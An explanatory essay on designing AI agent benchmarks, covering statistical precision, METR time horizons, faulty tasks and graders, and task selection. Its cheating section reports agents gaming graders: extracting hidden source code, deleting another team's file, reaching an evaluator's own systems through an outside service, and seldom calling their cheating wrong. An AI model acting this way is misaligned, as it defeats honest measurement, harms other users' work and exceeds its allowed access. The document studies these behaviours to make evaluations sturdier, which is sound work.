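A task tells a lot about ability if a small improvement changes the chance of a pass by much more than luck does. In this model, the slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, and the variance of a single pass/fail result is also $p(1-p)$. Statisticians define the information in a result as the slope squared divided by the variance, so here

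$$I = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

The information is 0.25 when the chance of a pass is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. About 25 tasks at 1% give as much information as one task at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that a model passes 99% of the time gives as little information as one it passes 1% of the time.

An improvement in ability is easier to detect at a pass rate of 50% than at 1%, even though the pass rate is most uncertain at 50%. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points at 50% and only 1 point at 1%. But one more unit of ability raises a 50% pass rate to 73%, a gain of more than four standard errors, while it raises a 1% pass rate to only 2.7%, a gain of less than two.

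Information adds up across tasks, so the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{\sum I}$. The table below applies this formula to three invented benchmarks of 100 tasks, with difficulties between 0 and 6. The last three columns give the standard error, so lower is better.

| Model's ability | Chance of passing an easiest task | All tasks at difficulty 0 | All tasks at difficulty 6 | 25 tasks each at 0, 2, 4 and 6 |
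|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

An agent benchmark needs tasks with a spread of difficulty because it has to rank both weak and strong systems, including next year's. Putting all the tasks at one level would be best if everyone who will ever take the test had about that ability. The mixed benchmark is somewhat less precise at either end than one specialised for that end, but its standard error never goes above 0.33.

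So Press's advice makes sense for part of a benchmark. Models rarely get worse, so tasks that no current model can do can help rank later ones. The benchmark also needs tasks that current models pass about half the time, or it will be of no use until better models arrive.

### How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks needed depends on the smallest difference the benchmark has to detect. For one model with a pass rate of 50%, the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ is about 5.3 points on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 2.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples of tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 7.5 and 3.2 points.

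If two models score around 50%, a gap of 10 points equals two standard errors with 200 tasks. A gap of 5 points needs 800 tasks, and a gap of 2 points needs 5,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Giving both models the same tasks makes this much cheaper, because many tasks are easy or hard for both. Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which exactly one of the models passes and $g$ the gap between their pass rates. The standard error of the gap is then

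$$\text{SE}(g) = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{N}}.$$

If the models disagree on 20% of the tasks, a 5-point gap reaches two standard errors with about 320 tasks instead of 800.

Designers who can't add more tasks often run the same ones more times. How much this helps depends on how consistent the models are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, the standard error on 89 tasks with this mix is 5.3 points with one run each and 4.5 points with six runs each. Running 534 different tasks once each, which takes the same number of runs as the second option, would reduce it to 2.2 points. Repeated runs are therefore a poor substitute for more tasks,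 though they are still necessary for measuring how reliable a model is on a given task.

Adding tasks doesn't help much if they don't separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Signal and Noise*, a study of tests used to guide language model development, judges a benchmark by how well it separates better models from worse ones relative to the random variation in its scores. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to more reliable decisions from small experiments. A benchmark designer can do a similar check before release by running a few models of clearly different strength. Adding a hundred tasks that all of these models fail would not help tell them apart.

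### METR's time horizon

METR's software benchmark is the best-known attempt to measure a very wide range of difficulty on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR first pays people to do the tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable timing. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

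$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness. This is the same model as before, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. At $t = h$ the chance of success is 50%, so METR can read the horizon off the curve. With a horizon of eight hours and a steepness of 0.6, for example, a model would succeed on 77% of two-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks.

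The horizon doesn't directly measure how long an agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a day, because the people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading.

This scale suits a growing benchmark much better than a pass rate does. Adding hard tasks lowers every model's pass rate, but it should leave the horizons roughly unchanged if the curve fits the models well.

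That condition holds only approximately. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Spacing tasks evenly by human time therefore doesn't guarantee an even spread of difficulty for AI. A suite with dozens of tasks in the two-to-30-minute range may vary far less in difficulty than it appears to.

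Gaps in the range can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot* criticises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon of 59 minutes, because the model passed almost 60% of the tasks that take people between one and two hours. The critic suspects that the cause was its score of zero on tasks of two to four hours. There were only six samples of that length, mostly cybersecurity contests. By the formula for zero passes, six failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%. And if the model was weak at cybersecurity in particular, the curve showed that as a weakness at long tasks.

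### Running out of long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how its task suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, with 73 additions and 15 removals. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models noticeably tighter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

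The new tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. The doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also changed its evaluation software, but it attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. A designer who expects to add tasks later should write down selection criteria at the start, or the added tasks will partly measure something different from the original ones.

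METR (2026) said in its February progress report that the larger suite was already nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally because the suite has few very long tasks and people have often guessed their length instead of measuring it.

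In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's estimate for the model was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR then warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The information formula gives a sense of how little five tasks can do. In the logistic curve above, the standard error of the horizon, counted in doublings, is about

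$$\text{SE}(\log_2 h) \approx \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}.$$

With a steepness of 0.6 and a 50% chance of success on each task, five tasks alone would determine the horizon only to within a factor of about 7.6 in either direction, and 31 tasks would determine it to within a factor of about 2.3. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the steepness is known. If a model passed every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon, and if it failed every task, they would set no lower limit.

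With so little data at the top, small decisions in the analysis matter. METR (2026) found a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones. According to Metavert, the first published horizon for Opus 4.6 had been about 14.5 hours.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were much worse. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon then depended on what to do with those runs:

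| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

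METR still uses time horizons, but its updated suite includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The current version dates from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. It also reports that models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer. The ceiling has therefore risen for work with checkable answers, but a week-long horizon on that work doesn't establish a week-long horizon in general.

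A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year. If the trend continues, a suite that is to remain useful for a year has to include tasks ten times as long as those the best models can do with a 50% success rate at its release.

### Why long tasks are hard to make

The obvious remedy is to add tasks that take weeks, but timing people on them is expensive. Having three people attempt each of 30 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work, or $360,000 at $100 an hour. Some people will also give up or get the wrong answer. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and relied on estimates for the rest.

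Such shortcuts make the number of hours less reliable than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

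Long tasks are also slow to run. An agent that works five times as fast as a person still needs eight hours for each attempt at a task that takes a person 40 hours, and a crash in the seventh hour can waste all the work done so far. METR's evaluations of about 1,000 runs would in theory take roughly a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch this to at least one or two weeks.

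Designers also can't make a long task by joining short ones. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. When such work lasts for weeks, it usually involves other people, goals that change and results that a program can't grade. Long tasks that are self-contained and easy to grade are therefore rare, and may not be typical of long work.

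MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, avoids part of this problem by using existing software. An agent can run a command-line program but cannot see its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The original supplies the correct output for any test, so grading is automatic. Existing programs also come in every size, including some that would take an engineer weeks to rebuild. But models saturated part of MirrorCode while it was still in development. One reason may be that the agent can check every guess against the original, which people writing new software can't do. Whatever the reason, a task that takes people weeks may become easy for models before a benchmark built around it is finished.

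### Tasks with adjustable difficulty

Designers can also generate tasks with a program and raise the difficulty as models improve. In AgentCE-Bench (2026), for example, the agent gets a partly completed schedule and has to fill the empty slots, using tools to look up the options. Each slot has its own requirements, and so does the schedule as a whole. The designer can make the task longer by leaving more slots empty, and more deceptive by adding decoys, which are options that suit a slot but break a rule for the whole schedule. The tools read from stored files, so the benchmark doesn't need a website or virtual machine.

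Generating tasks from adjustable settings lets the designer make them harder without having to time how long people take. The designer can find the settings at which current models pass about half the time, where each task gives the most information, and produce hundreds of tasks there. Models are also less likely to have memorised the answers to new tasks.

A benchmark may not keep measuring the same ability as a setting is turned up. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent fills each slot correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others. It then completes a schedule with $H$ empty slots with probability $r^H$. At $r = 0.99$, it succeeds half the time with 69 slots, and at $r = 0.995$ with 138. Adding slots could keep separating agents like these almost indefinitely, but the benchmark would measure only how rarely they make mistakes. AgentCE-Bench is more demanding than that, because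 its rules for the whole schedule mean that a choice in one slot limits the choices in others, but filling 138 slots is still unlike a month of debugging.

A generator can also have a hidden ceiling. If an agent may write and run code, it could solve small and large schedules with the same search program. More slots would then add computing time but hardly any difficulty. Designers can check for this by giving a strong agent all the tools the rules allow and plotting its success against each setting. If the curve goes flat near 100%, increasing that setting further is pointless.

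Having two settings also means the designer can accidentally choose a mixture that decides which model wins. One model may cope better with long schedules and another with decoys, so a benchmark with many empty slots and few decoys would favour the first. The designer should fix the mixture before seeing which model it favours and publish the results for each setting separately. The tasks take little compute, so testing a grid of settings takes only slightly more than producing a single average, and it shows readers where the order of the models changes.

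A generator is most useful for the middle of the difficulty range, where it can produce many tasks at the right level for current models with little effort. Generated tasks cannot show whether an agent could carry a real project through several weeks, so designers still need some long tasks taken from actual work, even if they can include only a few and the scores are imprecise.

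## Checking that failures and successes mean what they seem to mean

An agent can fail a task because the instructions left out a file name, or pass because the grader accepts an empty answer. The information formula in the previous section doesn't account for such faults, because it treats every pass as a sign of ability and every failure as a sign of insufficient ability. A faulty task can have a pass rate of exactly 50% and look ideal on a chart, so designers have to read individual runs to find the fault.

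### Hard tasks and unfair ones

The most detailed guide to telling good difficulty from bad is *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* by Bercovich (2026), who has written and reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench since August 2025. Bercovich argues that real difficulty is conceptual, meaning that the agent has to work out an approach and find out what went wrong when that approach fails. The guide is one reviewer's opinion, but Terminal-Bench publishes a short version on its website.

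Bercovich's favourite example is a task to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. The instructions are short and clear to an experienced engineer, but the task is hard because the Windows installer normally stops to ask questions in pop-up windows. The agent has to unpack the installation disc, add a file that answers dozens of questions in advance, add scripts that create the required user account, and rebuild the disc so that it still starts the computer. If one answer is missing, the installation stalls. The agent also has to judge from the size of the virtual disk when the installation has finished, and then restart the machine without the disc.

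The grader for this task searches the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 Windows files, compares the screen with pictures of the real login screen, and looks for an image that exists only if the setup scripts created the account. An agent that only copied the files or displayed a picture of the login screen would fail at least one of these checks.

The first version of Terminal-Bench left out the Windows task because it took too long to run. The installation alone lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the time limit was two hours. Much of that time is spent waiting, which Bercovich elsewhere counts against a task, because half an hour of an agent working on a problem is more interesting than half an hour of a compiler running. So even a task with the right kind of difficulty can take too long for a benchmark that many people are supposed to run.

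Other sources of difficulty lower the score just as effectively, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

Output formats cause what Bercovich calls clerical difficulty. An agent may calculate an invoice correctly but fail because it wrote a dollar sign and the grader accepts only a number. Bercovich agrees that models should get formatting right every time, but Terminal-Bench is meant to test something else.

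Hidden knowledge is harder for designers to notice because they already have it. Someone who writes a task about cleaning up misspelled invoices knows which misspellings are in the file, so their own solution catches all of them. An equally sensible method might catch a slightly different set and fail. One warning sign is a reference solution that repairs a fault without first running any command that would reveal it.

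Bercovich suspects that tight time limits hide a lot of useful information and would like graders to give partial grades that show how quality improves with time. Terminal-Bench's reviewers tried telling agents how many minutes they had left, but the agents acted irrationally towards the end.

Scarce memory or processing power is unfair if the instructions don't mention it, since the agent will assume a normal machine. It also makes results hard to reproduce, because a task that passes on one computer can fail on an almost identical one. (Limits like these can favour particular systems too, which a later section takes up.)

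Making a task bigger doesn't help either. Asking for text from 500 images instead of 50 adds work but no new idea, just as adding more empty slots to a schedule does.

### Deciding why a run failed

Before testing any agents, the designer should run a reference solution in the real environment and confirm that the grader accepts it, which shows that the task is possible. If the task involves chance, one run isn't enough. Bercovich ran one such task 25 times, each time training a small model of word meanings and using it to complete an analogy. The expected word ranked anywhere from first to fortieth in the model's list of answers. A grader that required the word to be in the top ten would have failed some good runs, and Bercovich never found a test for this task that felt satisfactory.

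The next step is to run several strong agents on the task, five times each, and look for what the failures have in common. Five runs can expose faults in the task, but they are far too few to measure a pass rate. If a flaw spoils one run in five, there is a 67% chance of seeing it at least once in five runs, and a 96% chance in fifteen runs from three agents. But an agent that fails all five of its runs could still have a true success rate of up to 45%.

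Someone has to read the failed runs and decide whether each agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair. The reviewer can turn the agent's log into an alternative solution and go through it step by step inside the environment to see where the grader rejected the work and whether the work was wrong at that point. One Terminal-Bench task about file permissions had two sets of tests. The first checked whether the right people could do the right things, and the second inspected the permission settings directly. Bercovich asks whether slightly different settings could achieve the same goal. If they could, the second set would reject a correct solution.

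Whether a failure is fair can depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. GPT-5 tended to open files in nano, a text editor designed for a person at a keyboard, and get stuck because it couldn't operate the program. In a benchmark of command-line work this is a fair failure, because nothing was wrong with the task and the agent could have edited the file another way. But if the benchmark is supposed to measure debugging, the same run is weak evidence of how well the model debugs. Reviewers can only settle such cases by going back to the definition of the ability that they wrote at the start.

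Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't tell why a run failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, has separate categories for agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and runs with insufficient evidence. Without that last category, reviewers would probably label doubtful runs as agent failures, because that is how the runs were officially scored.

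When only failures are checked, every correction raises a score. The audit of computer-use agents could find correct work that graders had rejected, but not wrong work that they had accepted. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of medical tasks, avoids this by reviewing the transcripts of several leading agents before it accepts a task. A task goes back for redesign if an agent found an unintended shortcut or if more than one answer was defensible.

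Unfair tasks can make up a large part of even a popular benchmark. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbade it to cancel, and some tasks were impossible because their dates had already passed. In the retail tasks, *SABER* (2025) found customers who asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had several on file. Such faults lower the effective ceiling and make differences between models harder to detect.

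The leaderboard offers a cleaned version with the remaining 26 tasks. Deleting tasks is quick but makes scores less precise. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 7.1 points with 50 tasks to 9.8 with 26. *SABER* instead corrected the faulty tasks, which is more work but better for a benchmark this small.

### Human experts as a guide to difficulty

The rules for Terminal-Bench 3 define difficulty by what is hard for a human expert. They exclude any task an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, which rules out most coursework-like projects. Bercovich considers this only a reasonable starting point.

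Models can read and cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But a menu that people operate with the arrow keys can stop an agent completely. These differences may partly explain why Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two.

A designer who relies only on human judgement will include some tasks that turn out to be trivial and others that are hard for uninteresting reasons. Trial runs with models reveal both. Bercovich considers these runs the best available diagnostic, but not the definition of difficulty, and thinks a task may not be great if its author can't show capable models failing at it in interesting ways.

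### What a pass should prove

The same care is necessary for successes, and here designers have a published checklist to work from. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used benchmarks and turned the problems they found into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 43 items, most of which serve one of two tests:

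- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent solved the task.

Together they form a chain from ability to success and from success to score. The words "if and only if" mean that each link can break in two directions:

| | Undeserved pass | Undeserved failure |
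|---|---|---|
| The task is at fault | SWE-Lancer gave agents access to its test files, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything | WebArena's websites limited the rate of requests, which stopped agents from finishing |
| The grader is at fault | KernelBench tested programs on too narrow a range of inputs and overestimated correctness by about 31 points | OSWorld's graders relied on details of live websites that later changed, and underestimated one agent by 28 points on browser tasks |

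Many items on the checklist concern particular kinds of grader. A grader that searches the agent's answer for a phrase should detect a "not" in front of it, and should fail an agent that lists every possible answer. A grader that compares the final state of a database with the correct one should accept every state that a correct solution could produce, and check that the agent changed nothing else. If a language model does the grading, the designers should first measure how often its grades match those given by people.

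Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. These proportions may not hold for agent benchmarks in general, because the selection favoured popular ones. But outsiders have examined popular benchmarks the most, so there is little reason to think obscure ones are better.

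### An agent that does nothing

One of the checklist's results is that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In these tasks, customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Doing nothing also leaves it unchanged, so the idle agent passes. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the idle agent.

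It isn't obvious whether the task or the grader is at fault here. Zhu and colleagues' introduction calls this a failure of task validity, because an agent can succeed without knowing the airline's rules. Their detailed assessment puts it under outcome validity, and the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench full marks for task validity. Both readings make sense. If the job is only to leave the ticket alone, the task is too easy, since an idle agent can do it. But if the agent must refuse the request and explain why, the grader passed an agent that did neither. In practice, what matters is that somebody ran the idle agent, because either reading leads to a repair.

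The impossible tasks are still useful, because an agent fails them if it gives in to the customer and changes the ticket, a mistake an airline would care about. The problem is combining them with the possible tasks in a single score. Suppose an agent completes 12 of the 31 possible airline tasks and correctly refuses 12 of the 19 impossible ones. Its combined score is 48%, only ten points above the idle agent's. Separate scores show the difference much more clearly. The agent gets 39% on the possible tasks and 63% on the impossible ones, while the idle agent gets 0% and 100%.

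τ-bench's grader works well in other respects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test that any designer could copy. It took the record of a successful run, changed one entry that the agent had written to the database, and graded the run again. The score fell from 1 to 0, as it should. It fell to 0 as well when the change was to a required answer. The test needed no model calls, so it cost practically nothing. It also confirmed the weakness for idle agents, although it found only 5 such tasks among the 115 in the retail set, or about 4%.

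Newer benchmarks have begun to publish this check. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests how agents use tools for everyday requests, reports that an agent passes none of 397 tasks if it sends one uninformative reply and stops. This result rules out only the simplest shortcut. A designer should also try an agent that lists every possible answer, one that copies any file that looks like a solution, and one that makes a random change.

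### Weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and CVE-Bench

In SWE-bench Verified, the undeserved passes come from incomplete tests. A repair can pass all the tests for a bug and still mishandle a case they don't cover. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yu and colleagues, which found that agents had passed 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) with incorrect repairs. As a result, 12 of the top 50 leaderboard positions (24%) were wrong.

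Such a small share of tasks can change so many positions because neighbours on the leaderboard are only a few tasks apart and each error moves several agents. If one agent drops three places, the three agents below it each move up one, so four positions change. The 24% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and Hu's analysis of the top ten showed that many of those positions were never reliable.

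CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications, had a larger error. One kind of attack extracts secrets by making a database pause when a guess is right. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command can appear there without the database executing it, so agents could pass without a working attack. This overestimated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the correction, which accounts for the 33% reduction in overestimation that Zhu and colleagues report for CVE-Bench. That 33% is a difference in percentage points, so it is much larger than a one-third reduction in the score would be.

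Zhu and colleagues found a different fault after agents succeeded at one type of attack every time in trial runs. They suspected a bug and discovered that agents could contact the target server directly instead of tricking the web application into doing so. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. The checklist recommends looking for such outliers in general. An easy task that agents always fail may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, those may contain a shortcut.

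### Whether anyone repaired them

The study itself included repairs to CVE-Bench. OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, no longer uses it.

τ-bench has gone through several rounds of repair. *SABER* released a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified in December 2025. The company Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, followed in March 2026 with Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which incorporates corrections from outside audits, including one by Amazon, and from contributors at Anthropic and elsewhere. The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, counts more than 75 of these corrections. They concern wrong answer keys, ambiguous requests and loose grading. Sierra's announcement doesn't mention idle agents, so anyone who uses the new version should run one first and print its score next to the others.

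Repairs also leave several versions of a benchmark in use under the same name. "τ-bench airline" can now refer to the original 50 tasks, the 26 that Princeton kept after cleaning, *SABER*'s corrected set or Sierra's. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, and a model can appear to improve by 20 points because someone fixed the answer key. Every published score should therefore include the version number.

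No single audit covers everything, so a benchmark can pass one and fail another. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts later audits by the part of the benchmark they examine. Some check the instructions, reference solutions and grading scripts, some check whether the grader's verdicts match what happened, and some compare an agent's claims with the record of its actions. It argues that the tools also need checking, since every score depends on them.

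### Cheating as a source of bias

The undeserved passes described so far were mostly accidents, in which an agent did something wrong and the grader didn't notice. Agents also deliberately look for weaknesses in the grader. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes this behavior, called reward hacking, as passing a task's checks while violating its intent. Bercovich helped build an automated check for it, and an audit of five public terminal benchmarks using such methods found that more than 15% of the tasks were vulnerable to reward hacking.

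If every agent exploited these weaknesses equally, all scores would be too high but the ranking might survive. But some models cheat far more often than others, so the weaknesses favour particular systems. Suppose a model can honestly solve a share $p$ of the tasks, a share $e$ of the tasks has an exploitable weakness, and the model cheats successfully with probability $h$ when it meets such a task and can't solve it. If weaknesses are equally common in easy and hard tasks, then

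$$\text{score} = p + (1-p)\,e\,h.$$

The second term is pure bias. Its size depends on the difference in $h$ between models, and the best recent evidence on that difference comes from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one of them, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of files, and it cheated by deleting a large file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

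| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

As a rough example, suppose two models can each honestly solve half of a benchmark's tasks, and 15% of all the tasks are open to cheating. If one model cheats at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate and the other at Astra's, cheating adds 4.7 points to the first model's score and less than 0.1 to the second's. With 800 tasks, that gap is close to two standard errors, so readers would probably take it for a real difference in ability. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong ranking.

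Weaker models can also gain more from cheating, because there are more tasks they can't solve. At the higher cheating rate, a model that honestly solves 20% of the tasks gains 7.5 points, and one that solves 80% gains 1.9. Cheating can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is.

These figures depend on treating Gray Swan's rates as if they applied to any benchmark, which they don't. Its definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, even if no grader is involved. The uncertainty is also considerable: for Claude Opus 5.5 the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that to explain it, though. (Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.)

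Measurements on a real benchmark suggest that the bias can be much larger than in the illustration. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating multiplied some models' pass rates by up to five. Earlier audits found far less cheating, including one by NIST that detected it in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark. A low rate in one audit therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for other models and tasks.

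There is little reason to expect cheating to stop just because models improve. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend from weaker to stronger models. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how developers train their models. Designers can remove one cause of cheating by removing impossible tasks. In one case AISI describes, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get around it that it ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems.

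Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis added an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, and then a stricter version that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even with the strictest prompt, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one. Because a warning affects some models more than others, adding one can change the ranking.

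Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace checking its records. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses a language model to search the records for cheating and has people review transcripts before it publishes any scores.

The better remedy is to close the weaknesses before release. Bercovich recommends running an agent with explicit instructions to cheat, and has automated this check for every new task proposed to Terminal-Bench. The check is necessary even if current agents behave well, because, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) explains, a benchmark isn't valid if its scores depend on an agent choosing not to use an available shortcut. Some agents solved vulnerable tasks honestly in the benchmark the paper examined, but the next model might not. The paper traced 19 of the 24 vulnerable tasks to information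 that the benchmark had failed to hide or to faults in the grading process. It recommends repairs such as keeping the grader's files out of the agent's reach and generating new secret test data for every run. Designers have to repeat the check whenever they change the environment, the harness or the scoring, because any of these changes can introduce a new weakness.

If evaluators discover cheating only after the runs, no way of scoring the affected runs is entirely fair. Counting them as failures penalizes models that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as passes rewards cheating, and excluding them can remove the most informative tasks, as happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can instead report a range. In Kouremetis's study, the average without cheating lies between 26.1%, if no cheating model could have solved the task properly, and 41.5%, if all of them could.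 To narrow that range, evaluators have to fix the weakness and rerun every model on the affected tasks, including models that didn't cheat, because the fix may have changed the tasks' difficulty.

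## Selecting tasks without favouring or penalising particular models

After removing faulty tasks, designers often find that current models can already do many of the rest. They usually then run one or more models on every candidate task and keep only the tasks those models fail. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), for example, had 599 candidate tasks, on which the best models scored too high to be told apart. It kept only the hardest groups of tasks, judging difficulty by the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

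Filtering out tasks that current models can solve is the easiest way to get the low launch scores that Press recommends. But it can make it look as if there is progress when there is none, and it puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage.

### Keeping what a model fails

shash42, whose real name is Shashwat Goel, explains the problem with a simple case. A strong model fails 30% of the candidate tasks, and the designers keep only those, so they can announce a score of 0%. If the failures were pure chance, the next model should score 70% on the same tasks without being any better. Goel grants that failures are never pure chance, since some tasks really are harder, but even a little chance makes scores rise faster than ability.

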